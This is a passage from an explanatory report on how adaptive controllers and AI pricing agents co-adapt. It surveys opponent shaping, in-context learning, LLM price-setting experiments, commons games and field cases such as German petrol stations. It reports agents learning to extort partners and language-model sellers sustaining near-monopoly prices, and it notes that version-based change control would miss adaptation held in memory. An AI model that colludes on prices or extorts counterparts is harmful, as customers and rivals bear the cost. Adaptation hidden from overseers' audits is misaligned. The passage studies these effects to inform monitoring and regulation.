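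Shaping can also lead to cooperation when policies respond to what the other side has done. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learn something close to tit-for-tat, the copying rule from the feeder. Two such agents would keep cooperating even after an engineer froze them both and the shaping stopped.

The basic form of LOLA requires the rival's parameters, payoff and learning rule, which a firm would rarely know about a competitor, and it looks only one step ahead. Model-free methods don't need this information. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues treat each episode of the game as one move in a larger game. The shaper picks a policy for the next episode, observes how the rival's policy changes, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its reward over many of the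 rival's updates.

Their method exploited simple learners almost as fully as possible in the prisoner's dilemma, and when two shapers trained against each other, they cooperated. The machine that steered people to its own optimum did something similar on a small scale, since it had no information about their costs and only compared its results under two rules.

A model-free shaper still depends on a rival that changes. If the rival is frozen, every episode presents the same problem, and the shaper can do no better than find a best response. A rival with fixed weights can still be shaped if it adapts through memory.

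### Between taking turns and learning together

When agents share a goal, having them learn at different speeds can make learning more reliable. Nekoei and colleagues pointed out that letting only one agent learn at a time removes the moving-target problem, and they built a training method around this idea. One agent learns at the full rate while the others learn at a lower rate, and the agents take turns being the fast learner.

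If r is the slow learning rate divided by the fast one, agents learn strictly in turn when r = 0 and all at once when r = 1. Values in between give two-speed learning. Nekoei and colleagues show that learning all at once doesn't always converge. Learning in turn converges to a point where no single agent can improve the team's result, but it is slow because most agents are idle.

The four users who shared a supply illustrate the trade-off if each user's payoff is P, the number that rises whenever one user alone moves to its best response. This makes them a team with the same best responses as before. Suppose each starts at 2 units, and in every period one user moves all the way to its best response while the other three move a fraction r of the way. P starts 1.6 below its maximum.

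| r | Shortfall in P after four periods | After eight periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (in turn) | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 (two speeds) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 (all at once) | Grows | Grows |

The team settles whenever r is at most about 0.7, so the slower users can contribute a good deal before they disturb the fast one.

In Nekoei and colleagues' experiments, two-speed learning outperformed leading decentralized methods on a set of cooperative tasks from EPyMARL, a public benchmark. The agents in these tasks share one reward, so none of them can gain at the others' expense by learning slowly. Owners who compete for a supply do have an incentive to be the slow learner, and on the feeder each would rather the other building adapted. They would also need to agree on who learns fast and when.

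## Models with fixed weights that adapt during an interaction

A controller with memory can treat different neighbours differently even after engineers freeze its weights. The frozen Q-learning policies in the pricing tests could do little of this because they responded only to the previous period's prices. Recurrent networks and language models can use much longer histories.

### A fixed rule that adapts

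Suppose controllers A and B repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. A follows a fixed rule. It cooperates for the first ten rounds, and after that it cooperates if B cooperated in at least six of the last ten rounds and defects otherwise.

If B always cooperates, A does too, and each earns 1 per round. If B always defects, A starts defecting after ten rounds, and both earn 0 from then on. Only the contents of A's memory have changed, though an observer might conclude that A had learned something about B.

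A recurrent network does the same thing with a list of numbers instead of a count. At each step, it computes a new memory m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t) from its old memory and the latest observation o_t, and chooses an action based on m_t. The weights in f stay fixed. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software puts the record of earlier rounds into each new prompt.

Strictly speaking, these policies are still frozen, because the same full history always leads to the same action or the same probabilities over actions. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models language-model sellers this way. But a neighbour can't treat such a controller as a fixed schedule, because its behaviour next month depends on what the neighbour does this month.

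B can also exploit A's rule by repeating a cycle of three rounds of cooperation and two of defection. B then cooperates in exactly six of any ten consecutive rounds, so A never stops cooperating. B averages 1.4 a round, the most that any rival can get from this rule in the long run, and A averages 0.2. B cooperates just enough to make A's cooperation worthwhile and takes most of the gain, which game theorists call extortion.

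### Training against a mixed pool of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks that develop such rules from experience. Their game has the same payoffs and lasts 100 rounds. Each agent is a small recurrent network that processes the whole history of the current game, or episode.

An agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent follows a fixed policy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent gets no information identifying its opponent, so it has to infer the opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves.

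The researchers used two training methods. A2C, a standard method, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. With their own method, PPI (predictive policy improvement), the network learns to predict the rest of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions with the best simulated results. Learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

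In two ablations (repeat experiments with one ingredient removed), cooperation disappeared and the agents ended in mutual defection:

- In the first, the agents received the fixed opponent's five probabilities, or a signal that they faced another learner, at the start of each episode. They no longer had to infer anything.
- In the second, the agents trained only against another learning agent. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training data with games of random moves, so A2C provides the cleaner test.

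Further experiments show why inferring the opponent's strategy leads to cooperation. Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. The agent identified its opponent's strategy and switched to the best response within a single episode.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The extorting agent earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. With these payoffs, an agent averaging 1.25 leaves its partner with at most 0.5. The researchers could not tell whether A2C had found a better way to exploit its partner or the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit.

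Because the rival's weights were frozen, the extorting agent could shape its behavior only through the rival's memory. In the models of fast and slow learners, the rival is the fast follower because it adjusts within 100 rounds, while the extorting agent leads by changing its weights over many episodes.

Weis and colleagues also trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and because both still adapted to their opponent, cooperation increased during the episode. Weight updates then increased it further across episodes. The PPI agents learned to cooperate, but some of the A2C pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

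| Stage | Within an episode, with fixed weights | Through weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | The agent infers the opponent's strategy and adjusts to it | Training against varied opponents creates this ability |
| Extortion | The frozen agent adapts by cooperating | The new agent learns how to exploit this |
| Mutual extortion | Cooperation rises as the episode goes on | Later updates strengthen it |

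If an owner froze a pair of cooperating agents, they would probably keep cooperating, because their weights already stay fixed during an episode. This is an inference, and it applies only to partners that trained together. Weis and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work in large language models, which adapt in context and train on diverse data. This is a conjecture, because their agents were small networks playing one game with two actions.

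### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each prompt included the goal of maximizing long-run profit and the firm's production cost. It also included both firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, plus two notes the model had written in the previous period, one with its plans and one with its insights. The prompts didn't mention collusion or give the demand formula.

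The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. This version led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. In the other, they only repeated that profit was the priority. That version led to higher prices, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

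If each period lasts five minutes, 300 periods take 25 hours, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would have needed about 14 years. The comparison leaves out the language model's training, which probably included a lot of text about pricing.

Fish and colleagues also showed that the notes affect prices. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced the model's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights and asked it for a price again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each shift is more than 8% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The weights and price history were unchanged, and erasing the insights can't explain shifts in opposite directions.

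It is less clear that the agents punish price cuts. With the instructions that led to higher prices, a rival's cut of 0.10 predicted that an agent would cut its own price by only about 0.01 in the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, but a response this weak would hardly deter a rival. The agents' written concern about price wars may do more to keep prices up.

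In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79. Their figures correspond to a collusion index of about 0.7 if computed from prices, but 0.43 if computed from profits.

The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models and beyond price-setting. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose quantities of several products and divided the market between them.

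### How well the high prices hold up

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. They mainly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. The model's memory held up to 100 periods of market data and its own latest strategy. They ran each condition ten times, for at most 1,000 periods per run. They instructed "patient" agents to value future profits and "myopic" agents to ignore them.

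| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |
| One patient agent, one frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
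| One patient agent, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Differences in patience or data reduced the effect but did not remove it. The five-seller result is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, so a price of 1.51 is about 15% above it.

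The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to update schedules. Against a frozen Q-learner, the language model's adaptation in context did not raise prices much. The resulting price was close to the 1.53 that frozen Q-learning policies averaged with unfamiliar partners. Prices were somewhat higher when the Q-learner kept learning, although 1,000 periods are far fewer than Q-learners usually need. Neither pairing settled, so both figures are averages of the lower price in the final period.

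A run ended early if the prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Since the agents' memory also covered 100 periods, by then it contained only nearly equal prices. These runs therefore can't show whether an unexpected price cut would later have broken the pattern.

### Language models that share a resource

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used test of how language models share a resource. Agents harvest from a resource such as a fishing lake for up to 12 simulated months and discuss their plans between harvests. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models in the original study sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting.

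*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without discussion, in which agents see the current stock and everyone's past harvests. The stock starts at no more than 100 units, and whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to a limit of 100. If the lake starts full and five agents take 10 units each, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the stock regrows to only 80 after the first harvest and 40 after the second, and the third harvest empties the lake.

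Those agents would have only two harvests to notice the problem and cut back. They also couldn't learn from the collapse, because it ends the run and the next run begins with an empty record. In the commons game that Perolat and colleagues studied, agents went through hundreds of depleted episodes before weight updates brought the harvest back. Adaptation in memory can be much faster, but in a setting like this it has to happen before the first collapse.

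Results still differ widely between models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests agents that can govern themselves in a GovSim commons. In one of its games, runs lasted an average of 2.8 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash, 10.2 with GPT-5.4 Mini and 10.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Experiments often use the same model for every agent in a group. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this so that differences in ability don't affect the comparison. Copies that read nearly the same record may change their behavior at the same time, like the four users who retrained together. This is an inference from the design, but if it is right, controllers from the same vendor could become synchronized even when the vendor releases no updates.

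### Shortening or editing the record

How much history a model sees can matter as much as which model is used. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in four of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
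|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 0% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more whenever the agents had some history. Some of the declines were small. For example, Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 38% with two rounds to 35% with 80.

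Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to what the record contains. An occasional defection leads to retaliation, and in a long record both stay visible for many rounds. To test this, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In one game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 7% of rounds when it had to reason first.

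Shortening the record can also protect a controller from extortion. If A's rule uses only the last round instead of the last ten, it becomes the copying rule from the feeder. B can then average at most 1, which it gets by always cooperating. With no memory, A would treat every rival the same way.

Record length also has to suit the resource. For a controller that acts every five minutes, 100 periods cover a little over eight hours, so at 4 p.m. the record of market data or voltages contains nothing from the previous afternoon. On the feeder, only the controller's written notes could show how building B behaved on the last hot day. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which has different language models compete as four firms, keeps only 20 periods and two notes of at most 40 words each.

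### Resetting memory

A reset stops a controller from retaliating for old defections, but it also erases what the controller has inferred about its rival. If an engineer clears A's memory every ten rounds, A cooperates in every round, and a rival that always defects earns 2 a round while A loses 1. Without the resets, that rival could exploit A only in the first ten rounds.

Fish and colleagues tested a partial reset on a single GPT-4 agent with no competitor. They erased both of the agent's notes after every period but left the table of past prices and profits in its prompt. The agent found the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept its notes. The notes therefore helped the agent learn about demand, but this test doesn't show whether they help two firms keep prices high.

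A restart or a switch to a backup server could clear a controller's memory without anyone intending to change its behaviour. Neighbouring controllers might then have to respond to what looks like a new policy, and to another change if staff restored an old copy of the memory. Both cases are inferences from how these systems work, not reports of incidents.

### Whether change control would notice

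Change-control rules that track model versions would probably not detect adaptation in memory, because the model file stays the same and an auditor would probably treat a growing transcript as operating data, like a temperature log. This is an inference, since the grid standards don't address such adaptation. The rules are more likely to detect a change to the standing instructions or to the length of the record, but only if the owner lists these as controlled settings.

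In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B (trained it further) on examples of forward-looking reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%. A version log would record the fine-tuning, because it produces new weights, but not the replacement of 78 rounds of history, which also raised cooperation substantially.

Logging the memory would let engineers investigate adaptation, though it wouldn't prevent it. For each decision, they would need the model version, the full prompt including any notes, the sampling settings and the output. For a recurrent network, they would need the values of m_t. They could then rerun the decision with one part of the memory changed, as Fish and colleagues did with the plans. A language model's output is partly random, so engineers would have to repeat each rerun many times.

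A log of prices or valve positions alone would not be enough, because the model's notes can contain conclusions from periods that are no longer in the record.

Approval tests that start with an empty memory have a similar weakness, because they examine only how the controller behaves when it is first deployed. Testers could instead load records of a cooperative neighbour, a hostile one and one that defects as often as it can without consequences, and check how the controller behaves after each with the same weights.

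## What has been observed where automated systems already interact

In the experiments so far, researchers decided when each policy could change, but in real markets and networks the owners decide this and rarely announce it. Field studies therefore tend to show in detail what automated systems did, but not whether any of them was learning at the time. The easiest cases to interpret are those in which none of the systems learned.

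### Two booksellers with fixed rules

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were asking more than $1.7 million for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

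Each daily round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57 and later at its peak of $23,698,655.93. The second price is almost exactly 1.268 to the eighth power times the first, which corresponds to eight daily rounds. Starting from $135, the price would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak under the two rules.

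Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a price high enough to cover buying one elsewhere. Prices spiralled because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been 0.9993 and prices would have drifted slowly down. If the sellers had repriced every hour, prices would have peaked after 51 hours, so the frequency affects only the speed of the spiral.

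On 19 April, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same rules, profnath would have charged $134.74 the next day and prices would have started climbing again. Eisen concludes that somebody noticed, but he does not determine whether that person changed a rule, added a price limit or just typed in a new price. An outsider could recover both pricing rules to several decimal places, but nobody outside the two firms knows how the policy changed.

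### Fixed settings in the Iberian blackout

Fixed rules can also cause escalation on a power grid. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described the sequence in a factual report that October. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, so when one of these plants cut its output, it absorbed less and the voltage rose.

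Other fixed settings disconnected plants once the voltage passed a limit. Each disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. The first large disconnection came at 12:32:57, and the grid had collapsed about half a minute later. The Spanish government's June 2025 report also blamed conventional power stations that controlled voltage less than they should have.

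Whether such a chain stops depends on how far apart the plants' limits are. Suppose each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kV. If the limits are 2 kV apart, the first disconnection leaves the voltage below the next limit and the chain ends. If they are 0.5 kV apart, every disconnection triggers another until no plants are left.

Half a minute is too short for retraining to have contributed. The investigators could also ask owners and grid operators for settings and recordings, which people who study competing firms usually can't do.

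### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Retailers A and B changed prices at any hour of the week. Retailer C changed them only in the early morning, and D and E changed them almost exclusively just after midnight on Sundays. A retailer that can reprice hourly has 168 opportunities a week to change its prices, while D has one.

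The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change by D, A made 0.8 more price changes to the same product than it otherwise would have (a 13% increase), and B made 0.3 more (34%). The extra changes came after D's and not before, which makes a shared cost shock a less likely explanation.

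The slower retailers also charged more. For identical products, B's prices were about 7% above A's, C's about 10%, D's 28% and E's 33%.

None of this requires learning. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A shop's most profitable response is to charge (12 + r)/4. If both choose at the same moment, each charges 4 and earns 32. Now suppose the first shop sets its price for the week, while the second runs a frozen program that always charges (12 + r)/4. The first shop earns most by charging 4.29, because the program raises the second shop's price by a quarter of any increase. The second shop then charges 4.07. The first earns 32.1 and the second 33.2, so both gain and customers pay more.

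Following was a disadvantage in the game with two water users, but here the follower gains more than the leader, because it responds to the leader's higher price by raising its own.

The price gap in the example runs in the same direction as the one in the field data, but it is only about 5%, compared with 28–33%. Much of the gap in the field data probably has other causes, such as slow retailers' customers caring less about price. Five retailers are too few to separate the causes. Brown and MacKay fitted a richer version of the model to their data and estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and retailers' profits by 10%.

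Hourly prices, like bids in Australia's electricity market, can come from a frozen program or a learning one. Brown and MacKay assume that firms update the program less often than it sets prices, so that it works as a commitment between updates. This is plausible, but they observed the repricing schedule and not the dates of any program updates.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence that deployed algorithms might learn to keep prices high comes from German petrol stations, which must by law report every price change within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Trade publications suggested that pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in mid-2017, but no public list showed which stations bought it.

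The researchers therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest break in each of three measures: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of changes went from about six price changes a day to nine.

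Well-managed stations might be more likely both to buy software and to earn higher margins, so comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize software for all its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them.

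The effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices after tax, depended on who else had adopted.

| Stations | Change in average margin (cents per litre) |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8, or about 9% |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No clear change |
| Adopters with competitors | +0.9 |
| Two-station postcodes where one adopted | No clear change |
| Two-station postcodes where both adopted | +3.2, or about 38% |

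If the software's only effect had been to predict demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The estimate in the last row is the most striking, but it is based on only about a hundred postcodes. Its standard error of 1.2 cents implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents.

Later versions differ in detail but show the same pattern. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe a version that used four markers, including responses to oil prices and the weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, the average effect was about 15%, rising to almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted. A talk announcement from MSI (2024) gives 30% for such markets. In the journal version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all the stations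 adopted.

### The year before margins rose

In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets didn't rise straight away. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms learned not to compete. The delay also counts against two other explanations. If the software had simply been bad at competing, margins should have been high at first and then fallen as it improved. If the cause had been a frozen program committed to following its rival, as in the example with two shops, prices should have risen as soon as the rival understood the program.

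The probability that a station followed a rival's price cut within five minutes also rose, by 6 percentage points in the first six months after both had adopted and by 23 points after a year. The station that was usually more expensive had undercut the cheaper one on about 10% of days, but this almost stopped. The growing response to price cuts is probably the strongest evidence that some policy changed after adoption, because it measures behaviour more directly than margins do.

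The study doesn't show what changed the pricing policy. The software might have learned continually from its own sales, a supplier might have installed a better model every few months, or station managers might have gradually loosened the limits they had set on the software's prices. Because the data stop in December 2018, the figure for more than a year after adoption comes only from markets where both stations had adopted the software by the end of 2017, and these early adopters may differ from the rest.

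The German case resembles simulated collusion less closely than the matching delay suggests. Assad and colleagues point out that profits in Calvano and colleagues' simulations barely changed for the first 500,000 periods, which would take about a year at one period a minute. But a station that changes its price nine times a day would need about 150 years to make 500,000 changes. A learner could also count each decision to keep the price unchanged as a period, though it would learn little from most of them. If the German software learned to avoid competition within a year, it probably used a much faster method, pooled data from many stations or did most of its training beforehand.

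Even the type of algorithm is uncertain. According to a published description, software from the Danish supplier a2i Systems repeatedly collects data, fits a neural network and sets prices. Assad and colleagues think this sounds closer to passive learning from past responses than to reinforcement learning. They cite theoretical work showing that passive learners that maximize only immediate profit can't reach collusive outcomes, though learners that plan a sequence of prices might. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted a2i's software, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there.

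All the adoption markers are patterns in how prices move, and a fixed rule that checks rivals' prices more often could produce every one of them. The study is therefore good evidence that prices rose where competing stations had all changed how they set prices. It is reasonable to guess that the new pricing methods learned continually, but the markers can't confirm it.

Assad and colleagues' results also fit poorly with Brown and MacKay's model, which predicts higher prices when only one firm gets faster at repricing. They found no significant change in a petrol station's margins after its rival adopted pricing software. This doesn't refute the model for online shops, where the fastest retailer could reprice hourly and the slowest only once a week, whereas the average petrol station was already changing its prices several times a day before it adopted the software.

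### Signals and the drivers who respond to them

Drivers adapt faster than conventional traffic signals, because engineers reset a signal plan only every few years, while drivers can change routes the next day. Researchers saw drivers divert to improved routes as early as the 1960s, after cities introduced area-wide signal control. However, most findings about the consequences come from calculations and simulations.

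A standard way to combine signal timing with drivers' route choices is to alternate between them. Engineers hold the signals fixed and calculate how drivers will spread out once none of them can save time by switching routes. They then hold these flows fixed, choose the best green times for them, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. According to *Traffic signal timing optimisation based on genetic algorithm approach including drivers routing*, Allsop and Charlesworth used this procedure in 1977 for a medium-sized network, and others soon showed that the result is generally not the best available. *Traffic Equilibrium with Responsive Traffic Control* also treats the procedure as a highly idealized model of what happens from day to day when signals respond to traffic.

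In a small example of what goes wrong, 20 vehicles cross a city every minute, each by one of two routes that meet at a signal. The short route takes 10 minutes plus a wait of x/g minutes, where x is the number of vehicles per minute that use it and g is the route's share of the green time. The long route takes 18 minutes, but its approach to the signal is four times as wide, so its wait is (20 − x)/(4(1 − g)) minutes.

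If each route gets half the green time, drivers settle with 7.2 vehicles a minute on the short route, and every trip takes 24.4 minutes. For these flows, the engineers can cut the average wait by about two seconds by raising the short route's share to 53%. But this attracts more drivers to the short route's narrow road, and once they have settled, every trip takes 24.5 minutes. The engineers then make another small improvement for the new flows, and trips get longer again. As they repeat this, the short route's share approaches 75%, with 12 vehicles a minute on it and trips of 26 minutes.

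Engineers who planned for the drivers' response would do the opposite. Every trip takes 23.5 minutes if the short route gets a quarter of the green time, and 23 minutes if it gets none. The alternating engineers never find this because they base each new plan only on the flows that the last plan produced. They change their plans rarely enough to act as leaders, but they respond to past behavior instead, as the slow learner did with its rival's past draws.

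Liu and Smith describe research that takes drivers' route choices into account when searching for the best signal settings. A simpler remedy is a signal rule that works well when drivers reroute. The rule Smith proposed in 1980 gives more green time to the approach where the wait multiplied by the road's capacity is higher. In the example, this shifts green time to the wide road and leads to the 23-minute trips.

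*Mutually Consistent Signal Control and Traffic Assignment* compared Smith's rule with two traditional rules in simulations. On simple networks, the traditional rules often led to several possible equilibria, so two cities with the same roads and the same rule could end up with different traffic. *Modelling responsive signal control and route choice* (Watling, 1996) added random variation to drivers' daily decisions and found that traffic conditions can look stable for a while but differ considerably from the long-run pattern. A road authority that checks its signals for only a few weeks after a reset could therefore misjudge the long-run pattern.

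The authority knows the date of every reset, so field researchers could study how drivers respond without guessing when the policy changed. It would be harder to measure the routes drivers would otherwise have taken.

### Daily retraining against a model frozen for years

Puffer, a live-television streaming site run by Stanford researchers, is a rare case where the update schedule is known and a frozen copy of the algorithm ran alongside the updated one. The site randomly assigns each session to one of several algorithms that choose how much to compress the next few seconds of video, and viewers don't know which one they have. In *Learning in situ* (2019), Yan, Ayers and colleagues analysed 458,801 streams from the trial's first months.

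Their algorithm, Fugu, pairs a conventional planner with a neural network that predicts how long each piece of video will take to arrive. The researchers trained the network on data from Puffer itself. With Fugu, video stalled for 0.12% of viewing time, compared with 0.19% with a simple rule that looks mainly at how much video is already in the buffer. With Pensieve, a controller trained in a simulator, video stalled for 0.17% of viewing time, and picture quality was lower than with the simple rule.

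The team retrained Fugu's network every day on a million samples from the previous two weeks, and kept a version from February 2019 that it never retrained. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, the retrained version had 0.17% better picture quality and 4.17% less stalled time than the 2019 version. At the 2019 stall rate, that is about a fifth of a second less stalling per hour of viewing.

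The true difference could be zero. Yan and colleagues calculated that even a year of data for each algorithm would be too little to detect a 20% difference in stalling, because a few very bad connections account for so much of it. Three years of data would narrow the uncertainty, but probably not to 4%.

For an owner deciding how often to retrain, this is useful evidence that a model trained on the right data can last for years. It is much weaker evidence about competition, because most Puffer sessions run on separate home connections and make up a tiny part of the traffic on any shared line. The internet changed during those three years, but not in response to Fugu. Daily retraining might matter far more if most of the other traffic came from controllers adapting to Fugu.

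### Bidding in electricity markets

Automated bidding should be the best place to look for co-adaptation in infrastructure, since the firms compete directly and act every few minutes. No published field study seems to distinguish frozen bidding software from software that keeps learning. Researchers have simulated learning bidders many times, but those results depend on the learning rule and update schedule the researchers chose.

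The data for a field study exist. Australia's market operator publishes individual bids after each trading day, and firms must record a reason when they change a bid. A researcher could look for breaks in bidding behaviour, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol stations, and test whether prices rose where all the competing batteries had changed how they bid.

Such a study would have to account for breaks in bidding not caused by software. In October 2021, for example, Australia began settling payments every five minutes instead of every half-hour, which gave every battery owner a reason to bid differently in the same week. Changes in fuel prices, new transmission lines and ageing batteries would cause other breaks. The reasons firms record for changing their bids might help rule out some of these causes, but a firm can give a reason without revealing that it had just installed a new model.

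### Dating a change of policy

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) say in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that the lack of information about firms' pricing technology was a main reason field evidence on algorithms and prices was missing for so long. The cases differ greatly in how much of the update schedule anyone could see.

| Case | Dates that observers had | What they had to guess |
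|---|---|---|
| Booksellers | Each day's prices | How the rules changed at the end |
| Online retailers | Prices by the hour | Whether and when the programs changed |
| Petrol stations | Every price change, to the minute | When stations adopted software, which software, and whether it learned |
| Traffic signals | Every new plan, from the road authority | How drivers would have behaved without it |
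| Puffer | Daily retraining and the date of the frozen copy | Nothing about the schedule |

Inferring the dates from behaviour can go wrong in two ways. A station with a frozen rule may look like an adopter if it starts changing its prices more often only because its rival has. Assad and colleagues checked for this and found 390 two-station markets in which only one station ever counted as an adopter, so one station's adoption doesn't usually make the other look like an adopter too. The method can also find the first switch to new software but miss every later update, which is harder to check for. If a supplier installs a new model that changes prices as often and as quickly as the old one, none of the markers will change, even if the new model competes less.

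Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software, mainly to find out whether competing stations use the same product. If the authorities also collected the dates of model updates, researchers could test whether margins rise gradually or jump when a supplier releases a new version. Jumps would suggest periodic updates, while gradual rises between releases would suggest continual learning or adjustments by managers.

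Owners of many controllers could go further and copy the Puffer design by leaving a random selection of them frozen. But controllers that share a resource affect each other's results. If building A keeps learning while building B on the same feeder is frozen, the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of learning. It would be better to freeze every controller on some feeders and none on others, then compare the feeders.
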